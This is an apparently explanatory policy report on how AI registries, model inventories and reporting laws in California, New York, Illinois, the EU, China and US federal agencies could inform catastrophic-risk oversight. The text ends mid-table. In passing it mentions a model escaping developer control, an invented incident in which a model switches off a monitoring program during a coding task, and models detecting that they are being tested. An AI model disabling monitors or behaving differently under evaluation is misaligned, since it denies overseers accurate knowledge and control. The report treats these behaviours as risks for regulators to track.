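# Which Existing AI Registries and Reporting Rules Could Serve Catastrophic-Risk Oversight

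## What a catastrophic-risk regulator needs to know

AI registries and reporting rules require companies and public bodies to tell an authority, or the public, about the AI systems they build or use. Governments have adopted such rules for purposes including consumer protection, fairness in automated decisions and national security. Newer laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union address the most capable models and the largest harms they could cause. Whether the resulting records would help a catastrophic-risk regulator depends on what they contain, when they arrive and whether anyone can check them.

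Suppose an official at the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which receives the state's AI safety reports, hears that a company is training a model that might help a small group carry out a mass-casualty attack or might escape its developer's control. The official would want to know which company it is, what the model can already do, who can access it, and whether anything has gone wrong. SB 53, California's law on such models, would provide little of this information while the model is in training. A large company will have published a general document on how it manages risk, and may have sent Cal OES a quarterly summary of any assessment of the dangers of using its models in-house. But the company does not have to notify anyone that training has begun, and it does not have to report on the model itself until release.

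A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. American state laws define the category by training computation, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while the model learns from data. Training computation is usually measured in FLOPs, each of which is one operation on decimal numbers, and the threshold is more than 10^26 FLOPs.

New York and Illinois have adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute in an online archive of AI laws, defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than 1 billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological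 or nuclear weapon; committing, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. Harm that builds up over many small incidents falls outside the definition, however large the total.

Internal deployment means a developer's own use of a model it has not released. The state laws use the word "deploy" only for making a model available to third parties. A developer can therefore use a model internally for months, to write code or run experiments, before any duty tied to release applies.

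### The six questions

No statute lists what a catastrophic-risk regulator should be able to find out. The six questions below combine material from two publications that come close to providing such a list.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes what developers should report and to whom. Details of development and deployment, including training runs that a company has not yet started, would go only to governments. Information about risks, harms and the measures against them would also go to independent experts, and to other developers if they report too. The proposal is based on argument and comparison with aviation, health care and finance; nobody had tried such a scheme for frontier AI. Several of the paper's contributors worked at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would have to file the reports.

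*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) names five areas where developers disclose too little: where training data come from, safety practices, security practices, testing before release, and effects after release. Its main evidence is a 2024 index that scored 14 large developers on what they publish. The average disclosure score was 47% for risks, 31% for the measures against them and 15% for effects after release. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill. The report does not endorse any legislation.

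The questions in the left-hand column come from the two works. Model weights, in the fourth row, are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

| Question | A useful answer | A useless answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who is developing? | A named company will start a training run above 10^26 operations in March, in two named data centres that it rents from a named cloud provider | The address of the company's website |
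| What can the model do? | With the model's help, novices got further towards making a dangerous pathogen than novices with a search engine did; the testers' method is attached | The languages the model supports, and whether it produces text or images |
| Where does it run and who uses it? | 400 employees use the unreleased model, and 12 named outside laboratories can use its full biological abilities | "For general use by businesses and consumers" |
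| How well do safeguards and security hold? | Hired testers took nine days to reach the servers that hold the weights; the company has closed the route they used | The company follows industry best practice |
| What has gone wrong? | On 4 May the model switched off a monitoring program during a coding task; no harm followed; cause and repair are described | No reportable incidents this quarter |
| Does the answer come in time to act? | Test results arrive three weeks before staff begin to use the model | A report that appears on the day of release |

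The useful answers are invented, but they follow items that Kolt and colleagues list in appendices on cybersecurity and biosecurity. The items include the cloud providers and physical locations used for a training run, the results of attempts to break in, full reports on any theft or leak of model weights, and records of who has used hazardous biological capabilities.

Most of the information that is useless to a catastrophic-risk regulator is information the law requires. When a frontier developer releases a model in California, SB 53 requires it to publish its website and the model's languages, output types and intended uses. A business customer may want those facts, but they don't help an emergency agency judge the model's danger. Large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. The usefulness of those summaries depends on how much they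 include.

Capability is probably the hardest of these things to report well. Kolt and colleagues ask how much a model improves on existing methods that use no AI, and what software tools and additional training the testers gave it. Without the comparison to existing methods, an official cannot tell a new danger from something a determined person could already find in a library. Bommasani and colleagues add that scores on exams written for humans may be a poor guide to what a model does in practice. They also cite evidence that models can often detect that they are being tested, so even a careful evaluation may understate the danger.

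The fifth question includes near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. When Kolt and colleagues wrote, the public AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports but covered only tangible harms from systems already in use. This is a serious gap for a catastrophic-risk regulator because catastrophes are rare, so near misses are most of the evidence it can hope to have before one happens.

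Bommasani and colleagues point out that different facts about a model become measurable at different times. A developer can estimate training computation before training starts, but it can test the finished model only after development, and the effects on society appear only after release. They also consider training computation a weak predictor of risk, so the earliest warning a regulator can get is the least informative about danger. No choice of reporting form will change this, but early notice is still useful because it identifies the company to which the regulator should direct its other questions.

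All six answers normally originate with the company, which has reasons to slant them. Bommasani and colleagues note that ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming fairly accurately while the firm stressed uncertainty in public. They conclude only that someone outside a company needs to verify its claims, and do not suggest that AI companies share ExxonMobil's motives. They also cite an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide whether it covered them and was followed by widespread "null compliance".

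Kolt and colleagues concede that a legal duty to disclose the results of safety tests may lead some developers to test less rigorously, and they suggest protecting companies from liability for what they report. They also say the recipient of the reports must keep them confidential, understand them, have the legal authority and resources to respond, and be independent enough to do so impartially.

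### The instruments and the laws

A regulator might get these answers from five kinds of instrument. A registry is a public authority's list on which developers or users must enter their systems, models or companies. A model inventory is an organisation's own list of the models it builds or uses. An authority sees it only if the organisation shares it or the law gives the authority a right to ask for it.

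Compute-threshold notification rules require developers to tell the government when a training run has passed, or is about to pass, a set amount of computation. President Biden's 2023 executive order included such a requirement, with a threshold of 10^26 operations, but President Trump rescinded the order. Know-your-customer rules, adapted from banking, require cloud providers to identify who is renting their computers and sometimes to report suspicious or very large customers. Incident reporting rules require developers to tell an authority when something has gone wrong.

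An authority can mostly use these instruments to learn who is involved and where. The Biden order also required the results of safety tests. Otherwise, the risk assessments required by the newer laws cover what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Four of those laws appear throughout this report.

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 1, 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) traces key elements of it to the California Report. The law covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It places heavier duties on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

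New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act's thresholds for computation and revenue match California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the text of the statute, covers frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state, and exempts academic research at accredited New York universities.

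Illinois uses the same two thresholds in SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to publish a safety framework and undergo an independent audit do not apply until January 1, 2028.

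The EU AI Act covers smaller models as well. Since August 2, 2025, it has imposed duties on providers that place general-purpose models on the European market. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), puts the threshold for the basic duties, on documentation and copyright, at 10^23 operations. The heavier duties begin at 10^25, where the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, can also designate a model below that level as posing systemic risk.

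The gap between the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds matters because many models fall within it. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI, whose figures CSIS relies on, tracked around fifteen models in that range and three above 10^26, the American threshold. These are outsiders' estimates, so the true numbers may well be higher.

### What the frameworks have in common

CSIS compared nine frameworks to see how far regulators agree. Six were state bills: SB 53, the RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315, the vetoed SB 1047, and bills still pending in Michigan and Massachusetts. The other three were the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for complying with the AI Act, the commitments that leading AI companies signed at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and a model law that the developer Anthropic had proposed.

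All nine frameworks include four measures: the developer writes a safety framework, publishes it (often with redactions), assesses its models for dangerous capabilities, and takes steps to reduce the risks it finds. Only Anthropic's proposal lacks security measures such as protecting model weights. The RAISE Act and the Seoul commitments lack whistleblower protection. Most of the nine also require incident reports, with varying deadlines.

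On scope the nine part company. CSIS sorts the disagreements under four heads:

- **Who bears the duties.** SB 53 and the RAISE Act bind only developers. Illinois adds duties for auditors, and SB 1047 would have bound the operators of large computing clusters as well.
- **Which models count.** The American laws combine a high computation threshold with a revenue test. The European threshold is ten times lower, and regulators can add models by name.
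- **Which risks count.** The American bills deal with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes with little human control, and most add loss of control over the model. The EU's code goes on to large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.
- **How bad the harm must be.** The American laws count deaths in dozens and damage in billions. In Europe a single death can qualify as a serious incident, as can grave harm to infrastructure, rights or the environment.

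The nine are not independent judgments. CSIS attributes the convergence to the people involved. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, backed SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU code, while Rishi Bommasani helped write both that code and the California Report. The same few companies lobbied everywhere. CSIS considers the result close to the minimum that all of them could accept.

The shared core also overlaps very little with the five instruments. In all four common measures, the developer writes about itself. Of the five instruments, only incident reporting is widespread among the nine. SB 1047 was the only bill that would have made computing providers check their customers.

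### Who supports the instruments, and where agreement stops

Registries and reports are appealing partly because people can want the same record for different reasons. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 lists three sponsors: Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic inequality; Encode, which began as a youth movement on AI policy; and the Secure AI Project, which works on severe risks. A group worried about discrimination or manipulation and a group worried about engineered pandemics both need to know which systems are in use and who is responsible for them, even if they then need different information.

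Companies have their own reasons to support disclosure rules. Bommasani and colleagues observe that companies already have much of the information a disclosure law would require, so the added cost is modest, and a record of good practice may reduce their exposure to lawsuits. Under the exchange that Kolt and colleagues propose, companies that report would receive their rivals' safety findings. A single predictable rule is also easier to comply with than many. Anthropic wrote its proposal to shape legislation, and CSIS finds that even some critics of earlier state bills now regard SB 53 as sensible and fairly light.

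National-security officials want to know what a model could help an adversary do. The Trump administration has generally opposed AI regulation, but its *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 calls for the government to lead evaluations of the security risks of frontier models. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. The White House then briefly considered having the government review models before release, but settled on a voluntary scheme in June.

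People who fear a catastrophe mainly want evidence before it happens. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, treats SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later, better policy. Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois act, gave a similar reason for it in a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats, saying that safeguards should be in place before a preventable catastrophe.

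The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) recorded two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, as opponents of SB 53. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations opposed the bill unless it was amended. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to react to the latest changes. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's attorney general.

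The clauses that legislators dropped show where agreement ends more precisely than any list of supporters. CSIS traced these clauses from bill to bill. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and none of the newer state bills requires this. An early version of the RAISE Act would have banned the release of models that pose too high a risk, but the final version does not. Legislators added mandatory outside audits to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed them before the final text. New York also dropped them, while Illinois kept its audits. Broadly, the parties agree that developers should write down what they do and report the worst events, but disagree about who may check a developer's account and who may tell the developer to stop.

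There is a separate dispute over whether the states or the federal government should make the rules. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that Illinois enacted its law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws that regulate AI developers. An executive order of December 2025 had already created a task force to challenge such laws in court. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives published a draft federal bill with much the same duties as the state laws. The bill would have barred the states from regulating AI development for three years.

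The present compromise lets AI companies decide whether to withhold a model from the general public. Anthropic chose to withhold Mythos, but CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled it to, and another company might have decided differently for commercial reasons.

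## Public registries of AI systems and models

A law that creates a registry has to settle who must register, what counts as one entry, what information an entry must contain, when it is due, whether anyone checks it, and what happens to a company that never files one. New York City's 2019 registry is an early example. Under an order from the mayor, city agencies list the algorithmic tools that support their decisions and materially affect the public. Agencies at first entered little more than a tool's name, its purpose and the date it came into use, and later added details such as the type of model and the training data. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) calls it the first significant registry of AI models.

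Registries in some other industries are checked much more closely than the AI registries in the EU and New York. American organisations that handle certain dangerous biological agents must register which agents they hold, who has access to them and how they keep them secure. Officials inspect the sites to confirm the entries and run background checks on key staff. The EU's chemicals registry covers every substance that a company makes or imports in quantities above one tonne a year, and the European Chemicals Agency evaluates what companies submit.

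### The EU database of high-risk systems

The EU AI Act classifies AI systems mainly by their use. According to the European Commission, the Act lists eight sensitive areas, including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement. A company that provides a high-risk system must register it in an EU database, and so must some organisations that use one. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, includes the annexes that list the fields. After the changes the EU made in July 2026, they are:

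| Who files | What the entry contains |
|---|---|
| The provider of a high-risk system | Contact details; trade name; intended purpose and functions; a short description of the system's inputs and operating logic; whether it is on the market, withdrawn or recalled; the member states where it is available; any outside assessor's certificate; the provider's declaration that the system complies with the Act; instructions for use, except in law enforcement, migration and border control |
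| A provider that considers its system exempt, although it works in a sensitive area | Contact details; trade name; intended purpose; the exemption it relies on; market status |
| An organisation that uses a high-risk system | Contact details; a link to the provider's entry; summaries of its assessments of the effects on fundamental rights and, where one is required, on data protection |
| A provider testing a system in real-world conditions | An identification number; the participants; a brief description of the system; the main features of the test plan; any suspension or early end |

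The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, shortened the database entry for exempt systems to save companies money. Providers no longer have to summarise why they consider a system exempt or list the member states where they offer it. Officials can therefore see in the database which exemption a provider claims, but not its reasons. The provider must still write down its reasoning before the system goes on the market, and national authorities can request it, but they will probably do so only if something else has made them suspicious.

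The certificate field best shows how closely anyone has examined a system. For some systems, an independent assessor reads the technical documents, can examine the training data and, as a last resort, can access the trained model. For others, the provider assesses its own system, and the main evidence of compliance in the database is a declaration that the provider issues under its sole responsibility.

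The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems in the sensitive areas from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. The EU delayed both because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duty to register depends on these rules, so in practice it is delayed too. Even after the rules apply, systems already on the market, including new units of them, will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2, 2030 to comply. The database will therefore probably lack many of the systems that people in Europe already use during its first few years.

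### China's algorithm registry

China announced its national algorithm registry in 2021 and expanded it with further rules in 2022 and 2023. As McKernon and colleagues described it in 2024, the registry covers algorithms that generate content and those with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", roughly the power to shape what people think or get them to act together. Developers file a self-assessment report and basic facts such as their name and the algorithm's area of application. They have 10 days from publication to file, so an algorithm can launch before it is registered.

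The registry's main purpose is to manage the effect of generative AI on public opinion and prevent social disruption. Whether a developer must file therefore depends on an algorithm's potential to influence public opinion, not on its training computation or dangerous capabilities. A company that kept a very capable model in-house would never trigger the 10-day filing deadline, even if the model could greatly help someone build a weapon. Still, the registry requires a self-assessment, whereas New York does not require one for registration and the EU database contains only summaries of assessments, provided by the organisations that use a system.

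### New York's registration of large developers

New York registers companies. New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the section of the RAISE Act on registration, forbids a large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement. The developer must also pay a share of what it costs the state to administer the Act. The statement has to include:

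- the developer's name and every name under which it does business;
- the address of its headquarters and of each office in New York;
- its owners, which for a private company means anyone who holds 5% or more, or did so in the past five years, and for a publicly traded company only those who hold 50% or more;
- three people who can answer the state's questions.

The developer renews the statement every two years, or sooner if a frontier model changes owners or the reported facts change materially. The state publishes a list of the companies that have filed.

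A developer with twenty frontier models files the same statement as a developer with one. None of the statement's four items covers the models, the computation used to build them or the data centres where they run. The ownership rule could interest an official worried about foreign influence, but much of that information would disappear once a company went public, because the ownership threshold rises from 5% to 50%.

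A company that fails to file, or to correct false information, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. Over a year that comes to $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company the rule covers. The state can also impose other penalties under the Act. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

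The system was just starting in late 2026. In September, Governor Hochul announced the first full-time hire for the Department of Financial Services' new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT) (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The office opened its registration portal on November 10, and large developers have until January 1, 2027 to register. A week later, state Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

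A new research centre at Binghamton University may provide technical help. *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026), a Taiwanese news article, reports that the centre will work with DIGIT to review developers' safety frameworks. The state could learn much more from those reviews than from the registration statements.

Smaller developers of frontier models do not have to register. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that they must still report critical safety incidents, so the state's first contact with such a company could be an incident report.

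### Why the registered unit matters

Suppose three firms sell software that ranks job applicants, all built on the same general-purpose model. The EU database would have three entries, each describing a hiring tool, because no field requires providers to name the underlying model. If testers then found that the model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, an official could not look up which registered products depended on it. The entries would also have given the official no warning, since ranking job applicants has nothing to do with nerve agents.

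The European Commission makes a similar legal distinction between models and systems. A model is a component, and it becomes a system only when someone adds further parts such as a user interface. Registering systems by purpose makes sense for harms that depend on how a tool is used, such as rejecting people unfairly. The harms in the American definition of catastrophic risk depend much more on what the model can do.

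The EU requires detailed records about models, but not in this database. According to the annexes in Osborne Clarke's copy, every provider of a general-purpose model must document its architecture, size, training data and training computation. For models with systemic risk, which the EU lists separately, the provider must also include its test results and describe its adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave. A provider based outside the EU generally needs a representative there, who keeps a copy available to the AI Office for ten years. The database entry for a hiring tool isn't linked to these files, but adding a field for the model's name and version would probably be enough to link them.

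A registry can also add information to a model's entry over time. McKernon and colleagues suggest linking a model registry to an incident database, so that officials can trace each incident to a model, and eventually adding evaluations by outside testers. But it is hard to decide what counts as one model. GPT-3 was a family of eight models when OpenAI published it, and by 2024 the name could refer to at least fifty.

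### A proposed registry of frontier models

McKernon and colleagues propose that national governments register frontier models before their public release. A model would need to be registered if it met any of four conditions: at least 10^26 FLOP of training computation; at least 10^14 tokens (small units such as words) of training data; at least 10^12 parameters (the values that training adjusts) active while it runs; or at least 10^23 FLOP combined with a dangerous specialism. The specialisms are nuclear, chemical and biological technology, cyberattack, and self-copying or self-improvement. A model would have a specialism if its training data came mainly from that area, or if someone had shown that it made such work easier.

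The authors set these numbers just above the models of early 2024 and expected governments to revise them. They cite estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halves every eight to nine months. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP in September 2024 could be matched with a tenth as much computation by about early 2027. A government that adopted the 2024 thresholds and never revised them would by then miss models as capable as those it meant to register.

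The proposal has eleven groups of fields:

| Field | What the developer would enter | What it could leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Legal name, company number, address and emergency contact; the name, version, release date and status of each model | Owners and major clients, which are optional |
| Openness | The licence, and whether users can get the weights, training data or source code | – |
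| Size | Total parameters, to within 10%, and the average number active in use | – |
| Training computation | Total FLOP, including later retraining and fine-tuning, to within 10% of an independent assessment | – |
| Training data | The number of tokens, to within 5%, and the types of data, chosen from a list that includes genetic data and chemical toxicity | Sources and copyright status |
| Architecture | The general design, the number and kinds of layers, and any external memory | Enough detail to copy the model |
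| Hardware | The total capacity of the computing clusters used, and the name of any cloud provider that runs the model | Locations and detailed equipment lists |
| Security | The measures that protect the weights, training data and source code | Proof of meeting a minimum standard |
| Evaluations | The methods and results of the tests it has run, including successful attempts to get past safeguards | Any test it chose not to run |
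| Functions | The model's purpose in plain language, other major uses found during development, and links to documentation | A full account of possible uses |
| Monitoring after release | The safety indicators it tracks, the levels that trigger a response, and when it would notify the government | The incidents themselves |

New York's form covers only part of the first row. The EU database covers organisation and function, plus a few lines on how a system works. China's self-assessment might overlap with the rows on evaluations and security, depending on what the company puts in it.

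Officials could not refuse an entry as they could a licence, and a developer that had run no safety tests could register by saying so. The authors defend this by arguing that the science of testing was too immature in 2024 for fixed standards. They wanted governments to build up knowledge and staff first, so they propose that officials run the registry themselves instead of contracting it out. They cite Boeing, which did certification work for the American aviation regulator. Investigators later blamed that work for some of Boeing's failures.

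Enforcement would come mainly from customers. Each registered model would have a public identifier, and any business that used a frontier model would have to check that it was registered or risk a fine. Developers that failed to register would also be fined a share of their annual turnover. The proposal compares this to the rule that American pharmacies must check a prescriber's licence before they dispense controlled drugs. The scheme should work well between businesses, since a phone maker or search engine operator would want a guarantee from its supplier. It would do nothing about a model that only its developer uses, because such a model has no customers.

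The proposal's timing leaves the same gap. McKernon and colleagues accept that a model can cause harm before release, for instance by escaping control during testing or being stolen. They note that American companies register drugs before clinical trials and pesticides before manufacture. They still set the deadline at public release, because earlier figures would be less reliable and developers build many models that they never release. They see registration during development as a long-term goal that needs a better-equipped government. This compromise was reasonable in 2024, but it looks weaker after Anthropic's decision in 2026 to keep Mythos from the general public, because a developer that withheld its most dangerous model completely would never have to register it under the proposal.

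### Objections and replies

Companies' first objection is that a registry would expose trade secrets. Training data and model design are among a developer's most valuable assets, and a leak could also help less careful developers catch up. In response, McKernon and colleagues ask for only a general description of the architecture and keep most of the entry confidential. They don't ask for the sources of training data, because they expect that demand to delay or defeat the whole scheme. A catastrophic-risk regulator would lose fairly little information through these concessions, since the entry would still list the types of training data and so reveal that a developer had trained a model on genetic data.

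The security objection is harder to answer. A government file on where the most capable models run, and how their owners protect them, would help thieves and saboteurs choose targets. Governments keep similar files on nuclear plants and chemical factories, but government records can be stolen. In 2015 hackers took 22.1 million records from the American government's personnel office. McKernon and colleagues therefore exclude the locations of data centres, while Kolt and colleagues, in the same year, wanted developers to report the physical locations used for training. The disagreement is partly about purpose: officials need addresses to stop a training run or investigate a theft, but not to inform future policy. Even without addresses, the information in the proposed security field would be worth stealing, so a government would have to protect the registry about as well as developers protect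 their models.

Entries also go out of date. New York's two-year renewal cycle is very long for frontier AI, although a material change triggers an earlier renewal. The EU requires providers to keep entries up to date, but the annex sets no interval. McKernon and colleagues proposed that developers confirm or correct each entry twice a year. Related models could share a family entry, and a developer would file a complete new entry when a version exceeded all earlier ones in the family by about 20% in size, computation, data or a dangerous ability. McKernon and colleagues rejected quarterly updates as a constant burden that would add little safety information. Developers have since begun releasing models faster, and one developer can now release several in six months.

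The EU has already removed two fields from its database because of complaints about paperwork. McKernon and colleagues answer such complaints by arguing that developers already have most of the information and that a registry should include only what serves a stated purpose. Their answer is plausible for large companies, which measure their own computation and run their own tests, but they do not estimate how much staff or money a registry would require from developers or the government.

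They also say that the registry is not a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they list licensing, audits and mandatory off-switches among the things it could later support. A company that opposes these measures has a fair reason to oppose the registry too, and supporters would do better to defend those later uses openly.

The proposed government logo for registered models could also convince the public that a model is safe, even though a developer could earn it without passing any test. The paper that proposes the logo warns that weak safety tests can have the same effect.

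### Registries against the six questions

The table below scores the three registries and the proposal on what a regulator could learn from the required entries alone.

| Question | EU database | China's algorithm registry | New York | McKernon proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is developing? | Partly: the provider of the system, who may not have made the model | Yes, for published algorithms | Yes, for large developers | Yes, for released models |
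| What can the model do? | No | Perhaps, from the self-assessment | No | Partly: results of any tests the developer ran |
| Where does it run and who uses it? | Partly: countries and some users | Partly: area of application | No | Partly: cloud provider and computing capacity |
| How well do safeguards and security hold? | No: a declaration of compliance at most | Perhaps, from the self-assessment | No | Partly: the developer's own description and test results |
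| What has gone wrong? | No, apart from a recall | No | No | No: only the plan for reporting it |
| Does the answer come in time to act? | No: nothing on the model during training | No: up to 10 days after publication | Partly: the company is known early, its models are not | Partly: before release, but possibly after months of internal use |

New York could improve its scores without a new law. The registration section lists four items that a developer's statement must contain, plus "all the information required by the office". *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* confirms that the office can write rules. DIGIT could try to require the name of every frontier model a company is training or using internally, the computation used to train it and the date staff began using it. A developer might challenge such a rule in court as going beyond what legislators intended. If the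 rule survived, New York would have a list of unreleased frontier models, which none of the other registries would provide.

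## Inventories that organisations keep of their own models

If New York required developers to name their unreleased models, the state's list would be only as good as the developers' own records. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, shows how an organisation's internal list can relate to a published one. It keeps an internal inventory of its AI "use cases", meaning applications of AI to a particular task, and its parent department, the Treasury, publishes a shorter version. In December 2024 the published list had 49 IRS entries and the internal one had 107, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO). The rules let the IRS leave sensitive uses, some research and some common commercial products off the published list.

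Anything missing from the internal list will also be missing from the published one. GAO found that the IRS had omitted software from ID.me, a contractor that uses biometrics to verify taxpayers' identities, and several tools that help its criminal investigators gather information online. IRS officials did not know that ID.me was using AI. The IRS listed other tools late. It began work in November 2022 on a tool to spot possible insider threats among the users of its systems, but did not list it until June 2025. A frontier developer could train a model, use it internally and replace it in less time.

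### The federal inventory

President Trump ordered federal agencies to publish inventories of their AI in December 2020, and Congress later wrote this requirement into law. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set the current rules in an April 2025 memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. Each agency must have a Chief AI Officer, who maintains the inventory. The agency must update it at least once a year, send it to OMB and post a public version. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to file, and other agencies leave out AI in national security systems and most basic and applied research.

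OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists the fields:

- the name of the use case, the agency and bureau, a contact, and the stage of development;
- the problem that the agency wants to solve, the expected benefits and the system's outputs;
- the date when use began, and whether the agency built the system or bought it, with the vendor's name;
- the data behind the model, any personal information, and any demographic variables;
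- whether the use is "high-impact", which means that the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety.

For high-impact uses in full operation, agencies also answer questions about testing, independent review, monitoring, fail-safes and appeals. Most of these questions are multiple choice, so an official can learn that an agency tested a system without learning the results. But agencies must list AI that they are still developing or buying, whereas China's registry and the one that McKernon and colleagues proposed start around public release.

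The inventory has no field for the model or its version, but the vendors' names it lists can still be useful. After a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, the Trump administration ordered agencies to stop using the company's software. *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (Government Executive, 2026) found 25 mentions of Anthropic's Claude in the inventory, and those entries would have been a reasonable place to start looking for uses to end. The true number of uses was probably higher, because agencies can report twenty common uses of commercial AI in bulk.

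The latest government-wide inventory, for 2025, has 3,611 entries, of which 445 are high-impact. Government Executive counted 56 agencies and a 105% rise in entries in a year. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the think tank Brookings, reports 41 agencies and a 69% rise, starting from a higher figure for 2024. Neither percentage reliably measures how fast the government is adopting AI. NASA, for example, went from 18 entries to 425, mainly because it began to include research and development projects that it had previously left out, its spokeswoman told the news site FedScoop (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*).

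Many entries are incomplete. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some required risk information. At the IRS, GAO found at least one fault in 62 entries, and more than a quarter of all entries did not state an expected benefit. The IRS had suspended its quality reviews in early 2025 after staff cuts. Its officials said they would rather have a partial entry than none, which seems right for a list whose first purpose is to establish what exists.

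The Small Business Administration (SBA) published no inventory until March 2026. Its officials could not determine why, citing poor documentation and staff turnover, according to a second audit, also called *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which GAO published in May. In September the SBA's inspector general called for better classification of the agency's high-impact AI uses, as FedScoop reported in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

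Classification is difficult partly because the high-impact label brings extra work. By April 2026 agencies had to apply minimum safeguards to high-impact uses or end them. FedScoop reported that several agencies changed their inventories around that date and that some removed the label from particular uses. Agencies also decided that 110 uses were not high-impact, even though they fell in categories that OMB presumes to be high-impact. Many argued that the AI's output was not a "principal basis" for any decision. In August the federal personnel office advised that some AI support for evaluating job applicants probably falls outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Some of these judgments may be correct, but agencies save themselves work when they rank their own systems lower.

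### The bank inventory

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, to price investments and to estimate how much they could lose. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on the risks of these models. People in banking usually call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter.

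SR 11-7 no longer stands. On April 17, 2026, the regulators replaced it with a shorter text, SR 26-2, which is attached to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The old text remains useful as a design for an inventory, and the FDIC (2024), the agency that insures bank deposits, published its own version of it. The two differ considerably:

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
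|---|---|---|
| Which models are on the list | Those in use, under development or recently retired | Those in use or under development |
| What an entry contains | Purpose; actual or expected use; restrictions on use; inputs, outputs and component models; whether the model works properly; last update; exceptions to policy; the people responsible for development and validation; dates of past and planned validation; how long the model should remain valid | Enough information to understand the model's risks |
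| Who checks the list | Internal auditors assess whether it is accurate and complete | No specific check of the list; internal auditors, where a bank uses them, generally evaluate its practices as a whole |
| Generative AI and AI agents | No separate treatment | Excluded |

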